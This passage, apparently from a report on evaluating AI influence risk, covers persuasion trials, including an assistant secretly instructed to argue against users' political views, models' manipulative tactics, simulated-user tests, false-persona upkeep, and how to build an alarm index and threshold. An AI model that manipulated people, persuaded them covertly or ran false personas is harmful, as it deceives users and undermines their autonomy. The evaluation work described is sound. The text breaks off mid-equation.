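Some tactics may also backfire. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while othering and casting doubt on a person's surroundings were associated with more change in beliefs. Fear and guilt were among the three most common tactics, so a model that manipulates more often may mostly be using more of the tactics that don't work.

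The causation could also be reversed. A model might appeal to fear only when someone resists, so these appeals would appear mostly in conversations that were already failing. The correlations cannot distinguish this from a real backfire, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. A better test would randomly assign people to face different tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

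In an index, a count of manipulative tactics therefore cannot replace a measurement of their success. The count is still worth having, because Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it works.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these trials, people had agreed to discuss a particular topic. Velez and colleagues studied what would happen if a company hid a persuasive instruction in a general-purpose assistant. They built a chatbot with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

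After 3,160 people had used an assistant normally for four weeks, the researchers divided them into three groups. In the first group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on basic income whenever there was a natural opening. The second and third groups used an unmodified assistant for eight weeks. At the end, each person in the third group also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

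Eight weeks of covert argument shifted hypothetical votes by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted them by 21 points. The interval for the covert result runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so covert argument may have had no effect on hypothetical votes. On a finer measure that combined three questions, it produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to distinguish from zero.

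One reason for the difference is that the covert argument rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to talk about, but by the end 40 per cent had still never seen basic income mentioned.

The argument's rarity only partly explains its small overall effect. Even among people who received it, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The argument was also much shorter, with 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably contributed as well, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered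 an opening for the argument in the last day, the covert effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure, though the researchers warn against reading this comparison as causal.

The same assistant had shifted opinions in an earlier test, so the weak result was not due to a weak model. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it. When the assistant was instructed to present social media favourably, participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

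Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they did not use it noticeably less during the study. A company that pushed harder would presumably persuade more people but also annoy more users.

The experiment is good evidence against the effectiveness of slipping short arguments about one topic into other conversations. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that slants its choice of sources, or one whose developer has trained it specifically to persuade. Paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week made persuasion easier than usual, as did the choice of basic income, a topic on which few people hold firm views. But participants also knew they were in a study and had used the assistant for only a month before the arguments began, which made persuasion harder.

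The difference between the 21 points and the 1 point matters for an alarm because the first measures what a model can do once someone is listening, while the second also depends on how often it gets the chance. A developer can estimate how often that happens from its own records. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. If that share rose sharply before an election, the risk would rise even if the model stayed the same.

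### What cheaper tests miss

Trials with thousands of people cost too much to repeat for every version of a model, so developers also use automated tests.

The quickest method is a static benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. DarkBench, for example, tests for flattery and for tricks that keep people using a product. Static benchmarks give comparable results for every model, which makes them useful for tracking propensity to manipulate. Because no people take part, they can show that a model produces manipulative replies but not whether those replies change anyone's mind.

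An AI judge is a model that grades another model's replies. Akbulut and colleagues used one to find manipulative tactics in thousands of real conversations, far more than people could have read carefully. They had checked the judge against human ratings of 499 replies, all about public policy, so they did not use it for finance or health. A judge can also rate how persuasive a reply seems, but that rating only estimates how a person would react.

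In tests with simulated users, an AI model plays the person the system is trying to persuade. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews attempts to check such simulations, including one in which GPT‑4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at about 0.85 to 0.94.

The correlation is impressive, but it shows only that larger predicted effects go with larger real ones. It would be just as high if every prediction were doubled. That may not matter to someone choosing the better of two prompts, but an alarm that goes off at a particular score requires predictions of the right size as well as in the right order.

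Other checks have tested whether a simulated person stays in character. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of conversations about health misinformation, people rated simulated users at 3.87 out of 5 on average for how accurately the users reflected their assigned knowledge and beliefs. However, a simulated sceptic can sound like a real one and still give in much sooner.

Simulated users have done worse in comparisons with real users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested AI agents on practical tasks with real and simulated users. Even for Americans, whom the simulations should imitate best, the calibration error (roughly, the typical gap between success rates with simulated and real users) was about 15 points. Success rates with simulated users were too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderate ones. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026)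 took an experiment first run with simulated participants, repeated it with people, and got very different results, partly because the people settled for text that was good enough.

Neither study was about persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues give a more direct warning. Their model used manipulative tactics more often in artificially generated dialogues than with real people, so simulated users can distort measurements of propensity as well as success.

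A sensible arrangement is to run the automated tests on every version and keep human trials for major releases or unexpected changes in an automated score. The team should also run both on the same model from time to time. Otherwise the automated scores could gradually stop reflecting how the model influences people, without anyone noticing.

### Personas and long relationships

The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests that the scale and coordination of AI-generated content may matter more than the persuasiveness of single messages. If so, the most important things to measure are scale and coordination, which researchers have measured least often.

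The ability to run false personas is measurable in principle. A tester could build a closed copy of a social media platform, fill it with consenting participants, add the detection tools that real platforms use, and ask an AI system to keep a number of invented people active for a month. A natural score is the cost of each day on which a persona survives:

cost per persona-day = (model use + human labour + replacement accounts) ÷ total days undetected

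Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 personas cost $2,000 in total and last an average of 20 days. That makes 2,000 persona-days at $1 each. If the platform then improves its detection and the personas last only 5 days, the cost rises to $4 per persona-day, although the AI system is the same. To compare models, testers would have to keep the detection tools fixed. They would then have to update the tools in a separate test to measure how the balance between attack and defence has changed. Testers should also record human labour separately, because it is the part that a more independent system would reduce. A fall from ten hours of supervision a week to one could be an early warning even if the personas were no more convincing.

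Published work covers only parts of this. RealityTest, a benchmark that the UK AI Security Institute released in June 2026, tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. It measures a propensity, which a hostile operator would override by instructing the system to lie. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost per persuaded voter that Simon cites, but they studied campaigning rather than the upkeep of false accounts. For now, any figure for the cost of a sustained persona is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

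In the debating experiment, participants rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more human-like than the fast version, but it was about 4 points less persuasive. A system that has to pass as a person probably cannot send 300 words in a second. An index that took its persuasion score from the fast version and its score for passing as human from the slow one would combine abilities that no single system had shown together.

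The effects of long relationships with AI are just as hard to measure in a short session. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presented AISI studies in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. Moderately relationship-seeking systems created the strongest attachment. A satisfaction survey would have wrongly suggested that people's attachment was weakening. Testers need to record how often people return and how they feel when they stop, which takes months.

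### How results go wrong

Weak elicitation is the most dangerous error for an alarm, because it makes a capable system look safe. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested models that argued for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with nearly 4,000 Americans. When permitted to lie, several models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy, as well as lower it. OpenAI's GPT‑5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, and an instruction to use only accurate information made other models much less effective.

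GPT‑5.2 would therefore score low in such an experiment, but the score would reflect its safeguards and be weak evidence of its ability. A developer can test a version that does not refuse, but outside researchers usually can't, so their results often describe the released product rather than the model.

Velez and colleagues cite an earlier UK AI Security Institute study, with 19 models and more than 76,000 people, as evidence that extra training can also make models more persuasive. A tester who uses only written instructions may therefore underestimate how persuasive a well-funded operator could make a model. It helps to try several prompts on a small pilot group and then test the best one on new participants. The best prompt's pilot score will tend to be too high, because it probably came partly from luck.

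Ethical rules limit what these studies can test. Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, funds and supplements in their studies so that nobody would come to real harm, and explained the deception to participants afterwards. That was the right decision, but it means that trials only provide evidence about mild consequences, and any conclusion about severe harm goes far beyond the data. Secrecy can also limit what others can check. AISI shares only a few example transcripts from its experiments with debaters and canvassers, partly because a full set, labelled with how much each conversation changed someone's mind, could be used to train a more persuasive model.

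Trials are also slow compared with the pace of AI development. Hackenburg and colleagues collected their data between October 2025 and May 2026, and one of the models they tested was GPT‑4o, from 2024. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, and Google has since released Gemini 4. Measuring whether an effect lasts six months adds at least six months to a trial.

One way round this is to keep the platform, questions and control conversation ready, run a short trial before each major release, and, until new follow-up data arrive, assume that the same share of the effect lasts as with older models. That assumption could be wrong, and if people remember a newer model's arguments for longer, the index will underestimate that model's influence for most of a year.

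Results from one country may not apply in another. In the Google DeepMind studies, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, the Indian participants were more likely to act on their choice, for instance by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, even though the conversations strengthened their beliefs less often. Brewminate, an online magazine, reports that in an experiment on national elections, chatbots shifted American voters' ratings of the candidates by about four points or less, but shifted ratings in Canada and Poland by about ten.

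The choice of topic can matter as much. Gemini 3 Pro was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but the control groups may explain part of this difference. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which left less for the chatbot to add. In the British debating experiments, the AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policy issues. A developer that tested only the issue with the smallest lead would report about a third of the lead found by a developer that tested only the issue with the largest, even if both used the same model and method. Scores from different models are comparable only if the topics, countries and control conversation stay the same. The results for each country and topic should be available alongside the average, since a system could be harmless in most places and very effective in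 one.

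## Combining the measurements into an index

The trials produce results in several units, such as points of opinion change, pence donated and dollars per persona-day. Adding them would be meaningless, since the total would change if someone converted the pence to pounds. To get a single score, the team has to convert the results to a common scale, decide how much weight to give each one and choose a rule for combining them. It should then test how much the score depends on those choices.

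Statisticians who compare countries have long had the same problem. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a detailed guide to solving it. Its main worked example is the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight measures of a country's technology, including patents, internet use and years of schooling.

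### A common scale

Converting results to a common scale is called normalisation. One method, min-max scaling, gives the lowest result 0 and the highest 100:

score = 100 × (result − lowest result) ÷ (highest result − lowest result)

In the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, randomly chosen members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI systems by 12.9. Min-max scaling would give the public a score of 0, the debaters 44 and the AI systems 100. If a new model then moved opinions by 16 points (an invented figure), it would score 100. The older AI systems would drop to 73 and the debaters to 32, although neither had become less persuasive.

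The OECD notes that anyone using this method has to recalculate the old scores when new data extend the range. This is a nuisance in a country ranking but a serious fault in an alarm, since a model's score could fall below the alarm level just because someone released a stronger model. The team can prevent this by choosing both ends of the scale in advance and not changing them.

Another option is to divide each result by a reference value, such as a human baseline. The AI systems in those experiments were about 1.6 times as persuasive as the elite debaters and 2.7 times as persuasive as the public. These ratios are easy to understand and stay the same when a new model appears. But they depend heavily on the choice of baseline, so the team has to keep the same one.

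Ratios also need a real zero. In an OECD example, a country's score on an index of temperature and humidity rises from one year to the next if the temperatures are in Celsius but falls if they are in Fahrenheit. Opinion change has a real zero, because a conversation may have no effect, but the average attitude after a conversation does not. It therefore makes little sense to call an attitude of 60 out of 100 twice as favourable as one of 30.

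Consider an invented index with four components. On each component, 0 means no ability and 50 means the result of skilled human professionals doing the same task. The team turns costs round, so that a cheaper campaign gets a higher score. Two invented models get these scores:

| Component (invented scores) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 60 | 90 |
| Behaviour change | 60 | 90 |
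| Cost and scale | 60 | 50 |
| Sustained personas | 60 | 10 |

Model A is slightly better than professionals at everything. Model B is far better than professionals at conversation but very poor at keeping up false identities.

### Weights

A component's weight is its share of the index. With equal weights, each of the four components gets 0.25. The OECD calls all weights "essentially value judgements", which includes equal weights.

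Equal weights can also count the same ability twice. Persuasion and behaviour change both depend on what happens in a conversation. If models that score well on one nearly always score well on the other, a single ability may account for half of the index. The usual remedy is to check how closely the components correlate and give less weight to those that overlap.

Two highly correlated indicators may still measure different things. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but the OECD thought it debatable whether they measured the same thing. There is a similar case for keeping both conversation components, because someone may agree with a chatbot without acting on it.

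Experts can set the weights through budget allocation, where each expert divides 100 points among the components and the team averages the results. The OECD recommends this for at most 10 to 12 components, since people become inconsistent when comparing more. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever seems urgent. For example, a fake-account scandal in that week's news would probably increase the weight given to personas.

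Statistical methods such as factor analysis instead derive weights from how the components vary together. They correct for overlap but do not identify which component matters most for harm. They also require data from far more models than anyone has put through a full set of influence tests.

These methods can produce quite different results. In the Technology Achievement Index, patents received 17 per cent of the weight under factor analysis but 9 per cent when experts compared the measures in pairs. South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights and second with the experts' weights.

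Suppose the team gives persuasion a weight of 0.4 and the other three components 0.2 each. Model A still scores 60, but Model B rises from 60 to 66:

0.4 × 90 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 66

In a sum like this, weights work as exchange rates between components. One extra point of persuasion now makes up for the loss of two points on any other component. It would be better to ask experts how many persona points they would trade for a point of persuasion than to ask how important persuasion is, because many people would call persuasion important and still reject a two-for-one trade.

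### Whether a strength makes up for a weakness

The most familiar way of combining scores is the arithmetic mean, which adds them up and divides by their number. The geometric mean multiplies them and, with four components, takes the fourth root. For Model B, the two give:

arithmetic mean = (90 + 90 + 50 + 10) ÷ 4 = 60

geometric mean = ⁴√(90 × 90 × 50 × 10) = 44.9

Model A scores 60 under both rules because all its components are equal. The team could also use only the highest or lowest component.

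| Rule (invented example) | Model A | Model B | Assumption about strengths and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 60 | 60 | A point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else |
| Arithmetic mean, 0.4 on persuasion | 60 | 66 | A point of persuasion makes up for two points elsewhere |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 44.9 | Strengths make up for weaknesses only in part, and less so the deeper the weakness |
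| Highest component | 60 | 90 | One strong ability is enough for harm |
| Lowest component | 60 | 10 | Harm needs every ability, so the weakest one sets the limit |

The OECD gives a more extreme case, in which one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14.

The geometric mean also gives a team a stronger signal than the arithmetic mean when a model overcomes its main weakness. If Model B's persona score rose from 10 to 20, its arithmetic mean would rise by 2.5 points and its geometric mean by 8.5. If its persuasion score rose from 90 to 100 instead, the arithmetic mean would again rise by 2.5 points, but the geometric mean by only 1.2.

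An arithmetic mean also leaves out interactions between the components. The OECD cites research on air pollutants that did much more damage to plants together than the sum of their separate effects. Influence campaigns may well be similar, since reach multiplies persuasion in the simple chain, and this favours the geometric mean.

But this reasoning holds only if operators must get every ability from the same model. They might use Model B to write the arguments and hire people, or use another model, to run the accounts. The Russian operation with the fake research organisation combined AI and people in roughly this way. When operators can buy the missing ability cheaply, Model B's weakness with personas provides almost no protection, and 44.9 understates the danger. The persona score is irrelevant for a companion chatbot, which already has its users' attention.

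Choosing a rule therefore means judging the harm and what its perpetrators can get elsewhere. Suppose the team chooses an equally weighted arithmetic mean because it is easy to explain and fairly stable, and accepts that the mean can hide a dangerously high score on one measurement.

### Sampling error

Each component score comes from a limited number of participants or test runs, so it would vary a little if the team repeated the test. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. Normalisation can make it look larger. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effects of their human persuaders to within about 1.5 points, which becomes about 9 points on a scale where 50 stands for the elite debaters' 8.3 points.

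Suppose each component of the invented index has a standard error of 8 points, and the four errors are independent of one another. The standard error of the index is then:

√(8² + 8² + 8² + 8²) ÷ 4 = 16 ÷ 4 = 4 points

Averaging halves the error because a lucky result on one component often offsets an unlucky result on another. The index has a standard error of 4 points, so a score of 60 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 52 to 68. The difference between two models' scores has a larger standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. Their scores therefore have to differ by about 11 points before the team can be reasonably sure that one model is ahead.

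The index's standard error of 4 points assumes that the errors in the four scores are independent, which is optimistic. If persuasion and behaviour change are measured in the same conversations, an unusually receptive group of participants will raise both scores. If the errors in those two scores were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be 4.9 points. Weak elicitation is a more serious problem because it can lower all four scores at once. Adding participants doesn't correct this, and the standard error doesn't reflect it because it covers only chance variation.

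Other rules are more sensitive to chance. Suppose Model B's persona score came out one standard error lower, at 2 instead of 10. The arithmetic mean would fall from 60 to 58, but the geometric mean would fall from 44.9 to 30. If the persona score came out at 0, the geometric mean would be 0 regardless of the model's other scores.

Using the highest component score as the index tends to overestimate ability. If Model A's true ability is exactly 60 on all four components, at least one of the four measurements will probably come out too high by luck, and the highest will average about 68. A team that uses this rule has to correct for that luck or repeat the test that gave the highest score.

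### How far the score depends on the choices

More participants would reduce the standard error but would not help the team judge whether its weights were sensible. The OECD therefore recommends recalculating an index many times with different choices. In its test of the Technology Achievement Index, each run used a randomly chosen normalisation method, source of weights, expert and combining rule, and some runs left out one of the eight measures.

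On average, the 23 countries moved almost three places from their original ranks. The combining rule had the largest effect of any single choice and accounted for about a quarter of the variation in this shift. With equal weights, South Korea ranked fifth under the arithmetic mean and sixteenth under the geometric mean. Leaving out a measure accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation, and the normalisation method for almost none. About half came from combinations of choices, such as a particular rule with particular weights. The ranking was much more stable when the analysts kept the arithmetic mean and varied the other choices.

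This suggests settling the combining rule first, but the result for normalisation probably doesn't apply to alarms. Stretching the whole scale leaves a ranking unchanged because the models stay in the same order, but it can move a model across an alarm level, which is a fixed number.

The same kind of check is easy to do by hand for the invented models. If each component in turn gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0.2, Model B scores 66, 66, 58 and 50. If each component in turn is left out and the rest are weighted equally, it scores 50, 50, 63 and 77. Model A scores 60 every time. Both models have an index score of 60 and a standard error of 4, but Model B's score depends far more on choices of components and weights that reasonable people could make differently.

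The team should publish that range next to the score. It should also fix the rule and weights before testing a new model, because a developer who had already seen Model B's results could make a respectable argument for almost any score from 45 to 77.

### Missing tests

Long trials and persona tests are expensive, so some models will not have all four scores. Suppose nobody has tested Model B's personas. The mean of its other three scores is 77, which is 17 points above its score with all four included, a gap of more than four times the standard error. If the persuasion score were missing instead, the mean of the rest would be 50. Averaging only the available scores can therefore cause a false alarm or a missed one.

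The team could fill the gap with an estimate, a method called imputation. The OECD quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called this "both seductive and dangerous", because an estimated value soon looks like a measured one. Using Model A's persona score of 60 for Model B would give an index of 72.5, and readers couldn't tell from that number that a quarter of it was a guess.

Most imputation methods also assume that the reason a value is missing has nothing to do with the value itself, which is doubtful here. A developer might skip the persona test because it expects a poor result or an embarrassingly good one. Outside researchers may lack a score because the model refused the task.

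It is more honest to calculate the index for a range of possible values. If the missing persona score could be anything from 0 to 100, Model B's index lies between 57.5 and 82.5. The team has to run the persona test only if the alarm level falls inside that range, because otherwise the missing score can't change the decision.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. For example, the donation experiment had a £1 limit, so it could not have distinguished a model that could persuade people to give £5 from one that could persuade them to give only £1.

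Suppose the invented persuasion and behaviour tests cannot produce scores above 90, and a new version of Model B is really 10 points better on all four components. Its measured scores would be 90, 90, 60 and 20, and the index would rise by 5 points instead of 10. Understating the improvement is dangerous because progress would seem to slow just as the model becomes very capable.

A test can also be so hard that every model scores near zero until one suddenly scores higher. *a benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in writing a test of 1,000 questions. Making the questions about equally hard measures ability precisely, but only near that level, while varying their difficulty widely covers a wider range of ability less precisely. A persuasion trial could vary its difficulty by including some topics on which people have hardly any opinion and others on which they rarely change their minds.

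Even a well-designed test eventually becomes too easy. According to Epoch AI's *interpreting eci*, AI benchmarks typically saturate in one to three years. The team then has to introduce a harder test, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical method from psychology that can connect tests of different difficulty. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of models linking a trait that is not directly observable, such as knowledge, to the answers people give. The method estimates each test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question, or item, together, so a right answer to a hard question counts for more than a right answer to an easy one.

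Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the capability of the AI model and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50 per cent.

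An invented case shows how this joins two tests. Let both slopes be 1 and the difficulty of the easy test be 0.

1. An old model scores 73 per cent on the easy test. According to the formula, its capability is 1.
2. A second model takes both tests. It scores 88 per cent on the easy one, so its capability is 2. It scores 27 per cent on the hard one, which is the score of a model one unit below a test's difficulty. The difficulty of the hard test is therefore 3.
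3. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73 per cent. It is one unit above the test's difficulty, so its capability is 4.

The old and new models have the same percentage score on different tests, but their capabilities are three units apart. The comparison is possible only because another model, the second, took both tests.

The curve also explains saturation. A rise in capability from 4 to 6 would lift the score on the easy test from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent, which is easy to miss. A rise of the same size, from 2 to 4, would lift the score on the hard test from 27 to 73 per cent.

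In practice the slopes are unknown too, so one shared model is not enough. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they set both by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

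The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 41 benchmarks, according to its documentation, and requires at least four results for each model. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT‑5 scores 150. As with temperatures in Celsius, the zero point is arbitrary, and only differences between scores are informative.

This method differs slightly from true item response theory because it uses average scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to single questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore make the same questions count about twice as much. So the method doesn't remove the problem of choosing weights, because the choice of which benchmarks to include partly determines them.

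Epoch's method also complicates alarms because it recalculates all scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. A team using this method could keep the existing difficulties and slopes fixed between scheduled revisions, then adjust the alarm level to match the new scale at each revision.

### Why a general index may not track influence

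Using the Epoch index itself as an alarm for influence would be convenient, since it already exists and is free for outsiders to use. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted a measurement from outside the index, how long people need for the software tasks that a model can complete, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Persuasion might follow general capability in the same way.

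But none of the study's 38 benchmarks measures persuasion. Most cover subjects such as mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, and the closest to influence is probably one that grades creative stories. The index could therefore rise because models improved at mathematics, even if their effect on people stayed the same.

Persuasion also depends on things that a general index does not measure. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when its messages were shorter and its replies slower, though these changes did not make it worse at mathematics. Similarly, GPT‑5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories was unrelated to its general capability.

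A single number misses some specialisation, even within the subjects it covers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. An influence alarm should catch a modest model with extra training in persuasion, but a general index could easily miss it.

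Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes tests that the general one leaves out. An influence index could work similarly, but it would need results from many models that have taken some of the same tests. These results are cheap to collect when a computer can mark the answers, but very expensive when each one requires a thousand conversations with people. Many persuasion results are also changes in opinion with no natural maximum, so they must be converted to fit a formula for scores between 0 and 100 per cent.

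For now, a weighted mean is more realistic, but the team can borrow the idea of a shared model by running at least two or three older models on both versions whenever it replaces a test. It should do this each time to place the new scores on the old scale. The general index cannot replace a persuasion trial, but it is still useful for scheduling, because a large jump in general capability is a good reason to run a trial early.

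### Keeping the domains apart

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine separate scales instead of an overall score. The scales are based on human abilities, including language and social interaction, and each has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 means matching all aspects of the human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists helped to develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them.

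Separate scales remove the need to judge whether a strength in language makes up for a weakness in social interaction. They also suit AI because some of its abilities develop far ahead of others. Model A and Model B would be easy to tell apart on separate scales.

The scales have other weaknesses as an alarm. Social interaction is the area closest to influence, but formal tests of it are lacking, so the OECD relies on expert judgement. Its trial ratings date from November 2024, before most of the models in the recent persuasion trials existed. The ratings also describe the state of the art in general, so a developer could not use them to decide whether to release a particular system.

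Five levels are also coarse. Suppose the team divided its own invented scale into five bands of 20 points. Model B's persona score could nearly double, from 10 to 19, without leaving the lowest band. Model A would sit exactly on the border between the third and fourth bands on every component, and with a standard error of 8 points, its band would depend largely on chance.

The OECD's written descriptions of its levels are still worth copying, because they are meant to let policymakers understand a rating without interpreting test results themselves. An influence index could likewise state, next to each component score, what a system with that score can do, such as keep 100 personas active for a month with an hour of human help a week. Someone who has to act on a score of 60 would learn more from four such descriptions than from the number alone.

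## Grounds for placing the critical level

The two invented models in the last section both scored 60, ten points above skilled professionals. The score alone doesn't show whether a model at 60 is dangerous. Someone still has to choose the critical level and justify placing it there rather than ten points higher or lower.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which set out what a model must be able to do before it needs extra safeguards, from risk thresholds, which set out how much harm, with what probability, is too much. The critical level is a capability threshold, because testers can measure what a model does much more reliably than they can estimate the resulting harm. But the ability matters only because of the harm, so an argument for a critical level has to connect the two, and there are at least five ways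 to do this.

### Parity with human professionals

The simplest option is to set the critical level where a model becomes as persuasive as skilled people. One reason is that laws, newsrooms and ordinary suspicion developed to cope with human persuaders, so they may fail against anything better. The other is that software costs much less than the professional it matches and can hold thousands of conversations at once, so parity would put professional persuasion within almost anyone's reach. On the invented index, parity is a score of 50.

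The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets its warning line for biology at parity with human experts. The experts got 61.6 per cent of one test of laboratory troubleshooting wrong and 21 per cent of another, so the line is the average, 41.3 per cent. A model that makes fewer errors is a cause for concern. The laboratory calls the line a preliminary reference until someone has studied the threat in depth.

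For influence, parity with human professionals is a less convincing basis for the critical level. AI systems have already beaten elite debaters, yet the field evidence from 2026 shows no comparably severe harm. One reason may be that human professionals are not a severe danger themselves. Any large country has many thousands of salespeople, canvassers and press officers, and much of what they produce goes unnoticed. Parity can also be too high a threshold, because a less persuasive system can compensate by reaching enough people.

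The critical level also depends on which professionals the model is compared with. The elite debaters were more persuasive than the canvassers, so a model that fell between the two would exceed a threshold based on canvassers but not one based on debaters.

### Added harm compared with a world without the AI

People lied, swindled and ran propaganda campaigns long before AI, so one view holds that a developer is responsible only for the harm its model adds. The critical level is then the capability at which that added harm becomes severe. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure for dangers that AI worsens rather than creates. They add that this added harm should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a model that made telephone fraud 5 per cent more common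 could do more harm than one that doubled a very rare kind of fraud.

The difficulty is choosing which world to compare with. Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign using AI saves $25 to $52 per persuaded voter compared with a world without AI. It saves nothing compared with a world where a rival developer already sells an equally good model.

The second comparison allows danger to build up in small steps. Suppose, in the invented example, that a new model is acceptable if it scores no more than 5 points above the best model already available. The best score is now 60, and each release adds 3 points. Every release passes, but the seventh scores 81. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem if companies also include the models they expect from competitors in the comparison, because each company could then justify acting recklessly by saying that the others will.

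A fixed baseline, such as a world without generative AI, prevents this. But nobody can observe that world any more, and estimating how many scams or covert campaigns it would have had gets harder every year.

### Working back from a tolerable risk

Engineers in dangerous industries often start from the harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from a limit of this kind:

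1. Decide how much risk is tolerable.
2. Model the paths from an AI ability to the harm.
3. Find the ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

Suppose an election authority decides that AI should add no more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance that a covert campaign changes the result of a national election. It expects five serious attempts a year. Experts then estimate how much a model at each index score would add to the chance that an attempt succeeds.

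| Index score (invented) | Added chance per attempt, in points | Added chance per year with 5 attempts | Added chance per year with 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The critical level falls from 80 to 70 if the number of attempts a year rises from five to ten, even if no model changes. If the experts' estimates were all five times too low, a score of 60 would add 1.25 points a year, and Models A and B would both be above the critical level today.

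Nobody has the data to rule out an error of that size. There have been few incidents, and knowledge is divided because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the attackers. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different steps. For a covert campaign, one group could estimate how many people it reaches, another the share it persuades, and a third the share of changes that last, so that no group controls the final figure.

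Agreeing on what is tolerable is just as hard. Even where regulators can count deaths, their limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Influence has no agreed unit of harm. Koessler and colleagues think companies should not use this as a reason to neglect disinformation and societal disruption, but accept that someone has to develop suitable measures first. For now, they advise letting risk estimates inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

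Even a rough calculation of this kind is useful because it makes disagreements specific. Someone who thinks 80 is too high has to dispute the number of attempts, the added chance or the 1-point limit, and can then look for evidence about that figure.

### A tipping point in a model of society

The last method requires a choice about how much harm to accept. Placing the critical level at a tipping point might avoid that choice. This assumes that beyond some level of AI ability, damage feeds on itself and becomes very hard to reverse, rather than growing steadily with ability. The critical level would then be a property of society that researchers could discover.

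Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a model of this kind for a neighbouring problem, the loss of human skills as people hand their work to AI. H is human skill, D is the share of work that people delegate, and K is the ability of the AI, all between 0 and 1. Skill changes over time according to this equation:

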